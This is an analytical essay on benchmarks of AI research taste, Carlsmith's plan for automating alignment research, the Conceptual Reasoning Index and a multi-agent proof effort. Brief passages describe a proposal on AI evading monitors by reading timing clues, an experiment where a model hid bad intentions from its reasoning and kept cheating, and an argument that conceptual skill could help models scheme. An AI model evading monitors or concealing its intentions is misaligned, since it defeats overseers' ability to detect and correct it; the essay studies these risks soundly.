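Africa predicts that AI will take over a task sooner if people can check the result easily, the task has a clear specification, feedback comes quickly, examples are plentiful, and the work doesn't draw on many fields at once. Strategic judgement fares poorly on all five criteria. But Africa acknowledges that taste may turn out to be mostly reasoning and search, in which case it could arrive suddenly. The eighteen months end in September 2027, so half have passed.

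### The parts of taste

*TastyBench*, a small study from December 2025, separates strategic taste from tactical taste. Strategic taste is skill at choosing what to work on, including noticing when an odd result deserves a closer look. Tactical taste is skill at designing experiments that can distinguish between explanations, and at interpreting the results.

The researchers tried to measure strategic taste with 38 papers on training language models, ranked by how quickly each had gathered citations. Models read short summaries of two papers at a time and chose the more promising project. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. But nobody asked people to make the same choices, so it is unclear whether the models had poor taste or the citations were unpredictable.

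Two larger tests followed in 2026, both with a human comparison. TASTE mainly tests judgment about which research is worth doing, while TasteVal tests only judgment about how to do it.

### TASTE: which proposal is better?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weak ones. They did the work in Anthropic's Fellows Program, a research fellowship, and published it in August. They built the test in four stages:

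1. They collected 93 proposals by full-time safety researchers and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what question might have prompted each one. After discarding some questions and adding others, they had 45.
2. Opus 4.6 wrote new proposals, three for each question. One was a plan to find out whether an AI can learn how its monitors work from clues such as delays, and whether this helps it evade them.
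3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.
4. From these scores the team picked pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion and with strong confidence, had scored at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs.

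This left 92 pairs, made from 50 proposals. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

This much filtering was necessary because the researchers agreed so little. Before any discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, strongly confident preferences matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time, but less confident ones still matched no more often than chance.

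Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the final pairs at 77%. Often no second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team drew a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers who had scored it and had not discussed it with the first researcher. Suppose those researchers gave proposal A a 4 and a 3, and proposal B a 2 and a 4. Of the four possible draws, two favour A, one favours B, and one is a tie, which is excluded. If the first researcher preferred A, the others agree in two of the three draws that count. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

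The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The others scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly different from guessing. With so few pairs, each score could be off by plus or minus 10 points or so. If all 19 models had guessed at random, independently of each other, the best would probably also have scored close to 60%.

Fable 5's result may still be more than luck. The model scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. The gain was the same when it had to score proposals one at a time. It also picked the right proposal in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

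That implies it got only about four of the remaining 18 pairs right, in which both proposals answered the same question. Models tended to choose the proposal that answered the question better, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. So part of the gap between models and people may come from misapplied instructions, which developers could probably fix, rather than from poor taste.

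The researchers also had an advantage because, as a reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, they had talked over their judgements and the models had not. One of the test's makers granted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their judgements. Another reader worked out that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had used few tokens and no web search, so both sides could have considered the proposals more carefully.

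Even so, the task resembles one in a bootstrapping plan, where people supervising automated research would have to choose among AI-written proposals like these. In August 2026, AI could not reliably make that choice for them.

### TasteVal: who gets more out of an experiment?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) assigns the problems instead of letting participants choose them. Its eight machine-learning tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts, each have a score to improve. A "Researcher", either a model or a human expert, decides what to try and what the results mean. A "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, which keeps coding skill out of the comparison. The Coder isn't told whether its instructions come from a person.

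They keep the real tasks secret but published an unused one as an example. The Researcher has about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small model. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share with no filtering, so that later experiments have a baseline to beat.

Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject before they started, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline, so the baseline is a harder standard than an average expert. These experts could run whole projects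 without writing any code, which is some evidence for Africa's forecast about execution.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach the same score

In Jaffe and Sherburn's worked example, the expert needs all 40 hours to reach a final score, and the model matches it after 20. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2, so on this task replacing the expert with the model saves as much time as a chip that runs twice as fast. The model finishes with 1.5 times the expert's score, but that doesn't change the multiplier.

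When a model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's score instead. OpenAI's older model o1 had a multiplier of 0.07 because the experts needed an estimated 7% of its computing time, or just under three hours, to match its score.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This figure comes from a comparison with an earlier model, Opus 5.0. Jaffe and Sherburn then converted the result to the experts' scale. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, including salary.

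The interval is wide mainly because results vary so much by task. Multipliers for different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, and the overall figure is their geometric mean. A model that was 20 times as efficient as the expert on one task and a quarter as efficient on another would average about 2.2. So even this one part of taste is jagged, and Opus 5.5 has passed the experts only if "human-level" means an average across tasks.

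### Three months or fourteen?

Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores, which don't account for how long a model took, have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up.

These figures are compatible because progress within a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches 90% of their final score in ten hours and needs another thirty for the rest. A model that reaches only 90% in 40 hours has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. If its successor matches the expert's full score in 40 hours, its score is only 11% higher, but the multiplier quadruples to 1.

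A lab short of chips or time should care about the multiplier. If it needs a safeguard to reach a certain quality, it should care more about the final score, which is improving much more slowly.

Models are improving even more slowly at one component of taste, predicting how experiments will turn out. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given earlier attempts. The best models closed about half the gap in accuracy between a naive rule, which assumes that the next score will equal the last one, and the best possible predictions given the randomness in the results. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of that gap by October 2030.

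### Without a score, and with noise

For four of the TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the data a Researcher could use to check its progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The experts also never worked under these conditions, so the models might compare better with people who did.

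Both models responded by making their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. The newer model seems to have been better at designing its own measure of success, but this was only a first, partial trial of that skill, because a real score existed and the models only had to guess what it measured.

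Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. Training the same model twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores. The best experts measured this spread in their first experiment and later dismissed any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new starting point. TasteVal's tasks were designed to have little noise, so skipping these repeats probably does less harm there than it would in alignment research, where a chatbot may seem more honest in one set of conversations than in the next.

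Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They had a model sort 540 submissions by 18 models into four classes:

- Tuned: an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- Composed: a new combination of existing parts.
- Modified: a combination in which at least one existing part has a changed structure.
- Invented: at least one part that doesn't exist in the literature.

None counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the lack of invention doesn't put the models behind people on this test. But these problems apparently didn't need a new idea, at least not within 40 hours of computing, so the test leaves open whether AI could come up with one for a problem that does.

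### Why the two results don't conflict

Claude Opus 4.8 took both tests, so differences between models can't explain the results. Its compute multiplier on TasteVal was 0.84, close to that of the best experts, but on TASTE it did no better than guessing.

The tests cover different parts of taste and use different standards. In TASTE, the right answer is whatever an experienced researcher preferred, while in TasteVal it is a measured outcome. A model taking TasteVal can also try something and change course based on the result, whereas in TASTE it has to judge before anyone has run an experiment.

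Much of the difficulty may be foresight. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), fourteen models chose between possible paths in research and engineering projects. They averaged 51% on each of two kinds of research choice, but 58% on one kind of engineering choice and 36% on the other. So choosing a path in advance can be hard even in engineering, where AI is strongest.

Models seem to be getting better at small choices of this kind. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Models saw only what had happened before the detour and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal was better than the human's choice. It preferred the proposal from Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. In April 2026, it preferred Claude Mythos Preview's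 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, so the 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, but the rise is a sign of progress.

Dividing taste into parts makes a large difference to forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecast of AI progress, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate as the part they did. TASTE doesn't support that assumption, but it is too small a test to rule it out.

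### Which direction to take

TASTE is about choosing between finished proposals, but a researcher also has to come up with them. *IdeaTaste* tested this by giving six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, and *IdeaTaste* compared them with the papers that people in those areas published in 2026. The human standard was how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another. The proposals' similarity to those papers was about 26% of that standard for the earlier work they cited and 18% for their ideas.

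The models came closer to people in choosing what to study than in deciding how to study it. For example, one human paper addressed the problem that language models run slowly when their parts have to be fetched from slow memory. It proposed retraining the component that selects the parts to reuse recent ones. An AI proposal on the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would need next. *IdeaTaste* concludes from many such comparisons that AI's main weakness is turning a research direction into a concrete approach, and that it has less trouble choosing the direction. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that strategic judgement comes last.

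The evidence on directions is weak, however, because the models had help. The researchers examined directions in detail for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in one area. When the model chose its own topics, its proposals covered 36 kinds of task, compared with 200 in the human papers. Its proposals covered 192 when the researchers assigned topics based on how common each was in the literature and let the agents see one another's work.

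Resemblance to human papers is also a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas and got the lowest ratings from blind reviewers. But reviewers thought the proposals with no human counterpart were the least likely to succeed, so few of them seem to have been good ideas that people had missed.

The six models were mostly small or cheap ones. With stronger models, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a pattern much closer to that of TASTE and TasteVal. Hall and Myers had 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic propose studies of American politics. Graders, some doctoral students and some AIs, compared each proposal with a condensed paper by the political scientist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. Almost all the models released in 2026 beat Snyder on how convincingly the study would answer its question,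 while GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. But even the newest models mostly lost on whether the question was worth answering.

A design that looks convincing on paper may still fail when people carry it out, as the AI ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment did. The comparison also comes from a distant field. Even so, it suggests that the weakness in concrete approaches that *IdeaTaste* reports may reflect the models it tested more than AI in general.

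### "Better than human" when experts disagree

Hall and Myers noticed that their human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were good. They wonder whether the quality of a research question in political science is a meaningful concept, and if it isn't, AI has no standard to meet.

Alignment research may be in a better position, because some of its disagreements have causes that people can remove. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions between their researchers and sorted the reasons for disagreeing:

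| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, for example about how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

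Misreadings, confusing text and gaps in knowledge make up about a third. An AI that read carefully and knew the literature could beat people on these without any deeper judgement.

When researchers expect different things from a study, someone could find out who is right by running it. But the human proposals the test drew on were plans for four-month projects, so if the AI's proposals take as long, carrying out all 50 would take one researcher nearly 17 years. AI agents might do it much faster. Automating execution could therefore make it possible to check part of research judgement, and developers could train AI on the results.

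No experiment can settle how to weigh a very important problem against one that is easier to solve. Two researchers who disagree about this may both be reasonable, and siding with one of them doesn't make an AI better or worse than a human researcher.

Even where there is a right answer, a test based on agreement can't show much superiority. Suppose each researcher independently finds the right answer with probability p. Two researchers then agree with probability

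p² + (1 − p)²

which is 77% when p is about 0.87. A model that was always right would agree with the researchers' labels only 87% of the time, ten points more than the researchers agree with each other. Given TASTE's margin of error, that might be hard to tell from ordinary human performance.

Shared mistakes make this worse. If most of the field wrongly believes that some technique will work, researchers will agree with each other about proposals that depend on it, and a model that judges those proposals correctly will score lower. An AI could then match the experts by having the same blind spots. That would be a poor reason to let it choose safety research, because an automated researcher should help find blind spots that the whole field shares.

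TasteVal avoids the problem by leaving out whether the experts' score was worth improving and testing whether a model has beaten it, which anyone can measure. Benchmarks of argument deal with conceptual research more directly, but they also have to rely on experts who disagree.

### What is left of the claim

AI has acquired part of research taste before some more basic research skills. Given a problem and a score to improve, the best AI now designs experiments more efficiently than strong experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. It reached this level while models still had trouble with the much more basic task of checking that an improvement is larger than the noise.

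Africa's forecast is fairly consistent with this, because it counted much of experimental design as open-ended technical work and predicted that AI would make progress there. Its broader claim that AI won't substantially automate research taste within 18 months now needs narrowing to choosing problems and formalisation. The evidence so far supports Africa's forecast on choosing problems, but there is little of it. TASTE is from August and did not test Opus 5.5, the model that did best on TasteVal. Halving TASTE's margin of error would also take about four times as many pairs.

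Formalisation has hardly been tested. In March, Africa asked for benchmarks of it, and the TasteVal tasks with a hidden scoring rule meet that request only partly at best. A proper test might be to give a model a vague worry, such as that a chatbot is hiding what it knows, and check whether the measure it devises detects models that researchers have secretly trained to hide what they know.

Anthropic suggests that taste may be "just another AI capability", which models lack at first and later acquire, as they did the ability to explain jokes. That looks right for tactical taste. There is still little sign that models are acquiring strategic taste, beyond Fable 5's uncertain 60%, and the incentives work against it. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of its makers expected developers to build and train on tests with clear scores by default, and thought it uncertain how well the resulting taste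 would transfer to problems without clear scores. If it transfers badly, the gap between models' ability to design experiments and their ability to choose problems will grow as they improve.

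## Judging arguments: the Conceptual Reasoning Index and the dispute over conceptual research

If AI becomes good at running experiments well before it can judge what they mean, a laboratory could try to use the first skill to improve the second. Carlsmith's 2025 essay makes the most detailed case for doing this. The goal is AI that can safely do every alignment research task at least as well as top experts. Carlsmith calls this an "alignment MVP", after Leike's minimal viable product, though it is a much higher bar than the narrow system Leike described in 2022. Carlsmith expects some parts of the goal to be harder than others, because people can evaluate some kinds of research much better than others.

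### Three ways to check research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can tell whether it is any good:

- In "number go up" research, a clear score either improved or didn't. Much capabilities research is like this, and so was the work of Anthropic's automated researchers.
- In "normal science", experiments or proofs limit what people can reasonably believe, although someone still has to interpret them. One of Carlsmith's examples is a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised a model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. The model learnt to hide the intentions and went on cheating. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the training and look.
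- In conceptual research, people think and argue until they reach a view, and there is no answer to look up afterwards. Philosophy and futurism are typical. In alignment, Carlsmith's examples include early arguments that training might produce a model with aims of its own.

The main distinction is between the first two kinds, which experiments or formal methods can check, and the third, which only argument can judge. It doesn't depend on how much thinking the research takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because it made predictions that astronomers could test. Defining "agency" mathematically is largely conceptual work, because no proof can show that the definition captures what people mean by the word. Claims that only argument can judge may later become testable, as claims about deceptive models did once there were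 models capable enough to test them on.

People have been much better at settling questions in the sciences than in philosophy and politics, where experts have disagreed for centuries. For this reason, Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research and more worried about automating other alignment research. Mistakes in safety research may also be harder to recover from. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get another chance after relying on a flawed argument that a model is safe.

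### The two-step hope

Carlsmith's plan is to automate the empirical research first and then do an enormous amount of it, much of it on ways to check conceptual work. The experiments might include these:

- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them unaided, and see which kinds of AI help allow them to.
- Have one AI argue for the correct answer to a question and another for a wrong one, and see whether a judge who knows nothing about the subject picks the right side.
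- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, and see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
- Train a model on easy physics problems and see how it does on harder ones that people can still mark, as evidence about those they can't.

The last experiment tests the system that produces the research, while the others test ways of judging the research. Carlsmith thinks people need both kinds of evidence, and compares them to a detective's reasons for believing an alibi. The detective believes a detailed, consistent story partly because few suspects could invent one, but a superintelligence could, so the same story from it would be very weak evidence.

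All these experiments need questions with known answers, and most conceptual questions in alignment lack them. Carlsmith responds that philosophers largely agree about which objections are forceful even when they disagree about the conclusion, so researchers could at least test their methods on objections. That seems right for objections to a familiar theory, but less convincing for arguments about systems that nobody has built.

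The plan also has to get through its first step without much conceptual help from AI. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it can, because reaching expert-level AI researchers may mainly take a lot more empirical work of the present kind. If it instead takes more major conceptual advances than people can make, the plan becomes circular, because the AI meant to do the conceptual research couldn't be built until that research was done. Even on the optimistic view, someone has to judge from all the experimental evidence whether the AI researchers are safe to use, which is partly conceptual work. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that AIs will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them, so the need for conceptual work would continue after that.

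### A measurement that measured something else

One reader of the 2025 essay objected that ordinary science already depends on conceptual work. The reader wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a neurotransmitter, a chemical they release to signal to each other. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The shorter figure seemed to come from timing how fast the chemical left the gap between two cells and assuming that the cells had reabsorbed it. The reader believed that most of it had drifted away instead, and that the experiment had therefore measured drifting.

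A scientist who trusted only experiments would have repeated both measurements and got the same two figures. After trying other methods, the scientist would probably have concluded that biology is messy and that results depend on the method. Finding the error required noticing an assumption that the original researchers may not have known they were making. The reader expected that some of Carlsmith's own examples of empirical alignment research contained errors of this kind, but could not say which.

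Carlsmith agreed that normal science takes a lot of conceptual thinking, but replied that the distinction is about how people evaluate a claim once they have it. If an AI suggested that the chemical drifts away, biologists could probably test this, for instance by blocking reabsorption and seeing whether the chemical cleared more slowly.

The reader answered that this works only when the AI finds a fault. People can usually check a fault that an AI points out, but they can't check its assurance that a paper has none. The reader had already seen models praise an analysis and fail to mention that it rested on a confusion. Carlsmith replied that other fields have the same problem. When a company asks an AI for a better model design, it can test whatever the AI suggests, but it can't tell what the AI failed to think of. Biology and capabilities research both need AI that raises the important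 points unprompted, so solving the problem would be very profitable. The reader roughly accepted this, but doubted that anyone yet knew which training methods would produce such an AI.

Carlsmith's reply settles what the distinction means, but it is less reassuring about omissions because, as the essay itself says, the consequences differ. A company that overlooks a better design loses some money and will find out when a competitor uses it, but it may find out from an accident that it overlooked a false assumption in its safety research.

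Researchers can measure omissions to some extent by planting faults, as Leike proposed for code. Suppose 20 of 100 studies rest on a false assumption. If an AI reviewer finds 15 of them, it passes 85 studies, of which 5 (about 6%) are unsound. If it finds only 5, it passes 95, of which 15 (about 16%) are unsound. A laboratory could estimate how many unsound studies the reviewer passes from the share of planted faults it catches. But the laboratory can plant only the kinds of fault its researchers have thought of, and specialists had missed the assumption about neurotransmitters.

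### If the two kinds can't be separated

If the reader is right that useful experiments depend throughout on good conceptual judgement, then automating empirical research first doesn't produce a trustworthy tool for the second step. An AI trained only to get measurable results would probably repeat hidden assumptions on a large scale, and the results of a thousand experiments that shared a false assumption would agree with one another. The same problem would affect the experiments meant to show whether people can rely on AI for conceptual work.

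Anthropic's August study is a mild example of this. The winning method against deception did much better on the benchmarks than in the separate audit, so the benchmarks had not measured quite what the researchers cared about. This partly supports Carlsmith, since a second experiment revealed the discrepancy. But people had to think of running the audit and then decide which result to believe.

So a laboratory probably couldn't finish the first step before beginning the second. It would have to improve empirical and conceptual skill together, and increase the number of experiments only as fast as somebody could examine their assumptions. "AI has automated empirical alignment research" would also be a poor milestone, because an AI could run every experiment in the field while people still did the thinking that made the results useful. Developers would need to measure conceptual skill separately.

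### Three benchmarks in one index

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, built such a measure with Anthropic. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the index, which combines three benchmarks into a score where 0 is random guessing and 100 is the highest possible result.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Size | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
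|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a position | 1,461 arguments against 560 texts | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities or preferences that ought to fit together | 567 consistency checks | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions about decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | 100 |

LMCA, the largest part, assumes that people can judge an argument without knowing who is right. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most welfare. Nobody has settled whether utilitarianism is true, but philosophers can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare is sensible in general and nearly irrelevant against someone who has limited the theory to finite cases.

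One text in LMCA contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone, which many philosophers consider impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Another is that the second premise does, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

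Three raters gave the first objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the second 0.95, 1 and 1. The first fails because reporting what somebody believes is not making a moral claim. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the first objection 0.9 and praised its insight. Cooper and colleagues call this a typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

ACCoRD tests whether a model's opinions are consistent, which people can check without knowing the right answer. Caspar Oesterheld, who helped build it, illustrates the general method with Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open one containing $1,000. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about your situation, implies taking only the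 closed box. So a model should be at least as confident in taking one box as it is in the theory. If it is 60% confident in the theory but only 40% confident in taking one box, it has made a mistake, whether or not the theory is correct.

The index uses only the 567 checks that people approved, out of nearly 14,000 that models wrote.

DTBench is about decisions involving copies of oneself or predictions of one's own behaviour. A made-up question might put you and an exact copy in separate rooms, where each of you can either keep $1 or have $3 sent to the other. Evidential decision theory recommends sending the money, because your copy will surely do the same and you will get $3. Causal decision theory, which counts only the effects of your act, recommends keeping the dollar, since you can't affect what the copy does. A model can answer correctly without deciding which theory is better. According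 to Epoch AI, another 130 questions ask for models' own views on such matters, but they don't count towards the score.

### One person's ratings

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments in LMCA, and colleagues rated some of them again, for a total of 2,140 ratings. They scored each argument on several qualities, such as how central its point is to the position it attacks and how well the argument succeeds, and gave it an overall rating. Epoch AI explains that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts', multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling is 85 because the experts don't agree perfectly.

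The smaller 2025 version of the dataset included a direct comparison with GPT-5, then the best model. The table gives each rater's average distance from Cooper's first ratings and GPT-5's distance on the same arguments. A distance of 0 would mean identical ratings.

| Second rater | Arguments | Second rater's distance | GPT-5's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
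| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

So GPT-5 was already close to the experts, though clearly further from Cooper than they were. The experts also did well at settling their differences. Four to six people rated 52 arguments and then discussed them in meetings for seven to eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. In one case the raters largely agreed about how strong an argument was but held opposite views about its conclusion. Most of their disagreements came from interpreting a text differently.

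That is much better than the agreement among the researchers who scored proposals for TASTE, which began barely above chance. This may be partly because an objection to a stated position is a more definite thing to judge than a four-month project. But these raters also worked together and shared a detailed set of rules, so the expert baseline is close to one philosopher's judgement as her colleagues understand it. Good philosophers elsewhere might match it less well.

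Cooper and colleagues suspected that a model could also get a good score just by noticing an argument's style. In the 2025 version, arguments written by models were mostly weak, while the long ones the team wrote were almost always strong.

### How models score

Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the index in August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. The weights put the ceiling at about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). The leading models' scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and show no sign of levelling off.

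The parts of the index differ widely, which the total doesn't show. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the decision theory questions right, where guessing would get 40%, so that benchmark has little room left to measure progress. If Opus 5 did about as well, its weighted average on the other two parts was about 68, against a ceiling of 89. That leaves it about 21 points below the ceiling on those parts, compared with 17 on the index as a whole.

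The decision theory questions are also the least conceptual part by Carlsmith's definition, because they have correct answers that an expert can check. Models mastered them first, which fits the general pattern. ACCoRD fits less well, because the best models are still well below the ceiling even though anyone can verify that two probabilities contradict each other. Perhaps developers have had little reason to train for consistency on philosophical questions.

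Consistency may be a poor measure of judgement in any case. Oesterheld reworded 398 of the objections in LMCA and measured how much models' ratings changed. Across 32 models, worse judgement was only weakly correlated with inconsistency, at 0.38, or 0.19 when he included an outlier. GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models, although in the 2025 results it had been no better than random at telling which of two objections was stronger.

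Extra reasoning didn't help much in 2025 either. Thinking at length before rating slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.1's errors and slightly increased Claude Sonnet 4's, and most such differences could have been chance. The team's best guess was that companies had trained this kind of thinking on maths and code, and that it didn't carry over to judging arguments. If so, the improvement since then required more than better reasoning about problems with known answers.

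### Producing an idea

None of the three benchmarks tests whether a model can come up with its own arguments. Even in LMCA, models only judge arguments written by others. A conceptual researcher also has to produce arguments, and sometimes has to see that everyone has been asking the wrong question. The early argument that a trained model might acquire aims of its own was valuable because it described a possibility few people had considered, and a reader who could rate that argument perfectly might never have thought of it.

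Cooper and colleagues have a partial test of how well models produce objections. One model writes a new objection to a text, and a second model rates it after seeing three existing objections with their human ratings. They find the second model's ratings fairly accurate and hope to add this test to the index. It would still measure how well a model responds to a given position, which is easier than deciding what to think about.

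Outside such tests, AI already produces plenty of philosophy, but there is little agreement about how good it is. In *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, Weinberg (2026) reports that peer-reviewed journals have published articles written by AI and that AI-generated submissions have flooded some of them. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) calls many of these papers dubious but expects AI eventually to drive a significant part of philosophical research. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell have organised a competition to find out openly what AI can do. Weinberg (2026) describes it in *A Request from an AI*, written after an AI agent complained to him about the entry rules.

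A model that is poor at inventing ideas but good at judging them could compensate by writing many and keeping the best. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes a prototype built partly on this principle. It develops arguments, looks for objections to them and keeps a record that is open to challenge in later inquiries. Its first topics are philosophical questions about AI research.

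But filtering takes very accurate judgement when good ideas are rare. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is a real advance, and a model recognises it but also approves 5% of the others. Someone then has to find the good idea among about 50 bad ones. To leave only one bad idea, the model would have to wrongly approve no more than about one in 1,000. A correlation with expert ratings doesn't show how often a model approves bad ideas, and even perfect judgement can't help if none of the 1,000 ideas is good.

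### How large the gap is, and whether to close it

The gap between models' empirical and conceptual skills appears to be about a year, for the skills that researchers have measured. By October 2026, Opus 5.5 was designing experiments more efficiently than strong experts. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will begin to reach the ceiling on LMCA around August 2027. On that forecast, judging arguments is one of the later research skills that models will acquire, but it will not remain exclusive to humans, even though the history of philosophy might suggest that it would.

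AI is therefore catching up with the experts at judging arguments. It is harder to say whether the gap between this skill and AI's experimental skill is also narrowing, because experimental skill has been improving very fast and the two tests have no common scale. The August scores also leave out Opus 5.5. Nobody has a comparable trend for producing conceptual ideas, so a year could be a serious underestimate for conceptual research as a whole.

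The speed depends partly on what developers choose to train. Cooper and colleagues want them to improve conceptual reasoning selectively, so that AI can help with the risks of advanced AI before its more dangerous abilities arrive. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps present systems safe. On this view, models are already somewhat misaligned, and better conceptual reasoning would help them turn scattered bad tendencies into coherent plans. Supporters of the training expect it to speed up safety research more than scheming, and williawa expects the reverse.

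This overlap between useful and dangerous skills was already a problem for Leike's plan. Neither expectation has much evidence behind it yet. Developers could get some by training two copies of a model, giving only one extra practice at conceptual reasoning, and comparing their scores on the index and how often they scheme in tests. Someone would then have to judge whether the tests had measured scheming.

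## Ten thousand agents in 88 hours: speed, copying and the word "human-level"

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about ninety years nobody had known whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed becoming infinite. OpenAI's agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked together and had the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. Putting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours. Credit for the result is disputed. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that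 he and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denies this.

Most tests of AI's research skills compare people with one copy of a model or with a small team of agents, such as the nine in Anthropic's April study. "Human-level" also usually refers to one copy. But a company that has one automated researcher can run thousands of copies, and each may work much faster than a person.

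### How much work is 880,000 agent-hours?

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours, which would take a person working 2,000 hours a year 440 years. The agent-hour total is probably somewhat too high, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run, so fewer may have been working at the start.

An agent-hour is also very different from an hour of a mathematician's time. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem, or about 148,000 per agent-hour, which is roughly the length of a novel and more than any mathematician writes in an hour. But many of the agents must have followed ideas that led nowhere, and copies of one model are more likely than 10,000 different people to try the same thing.

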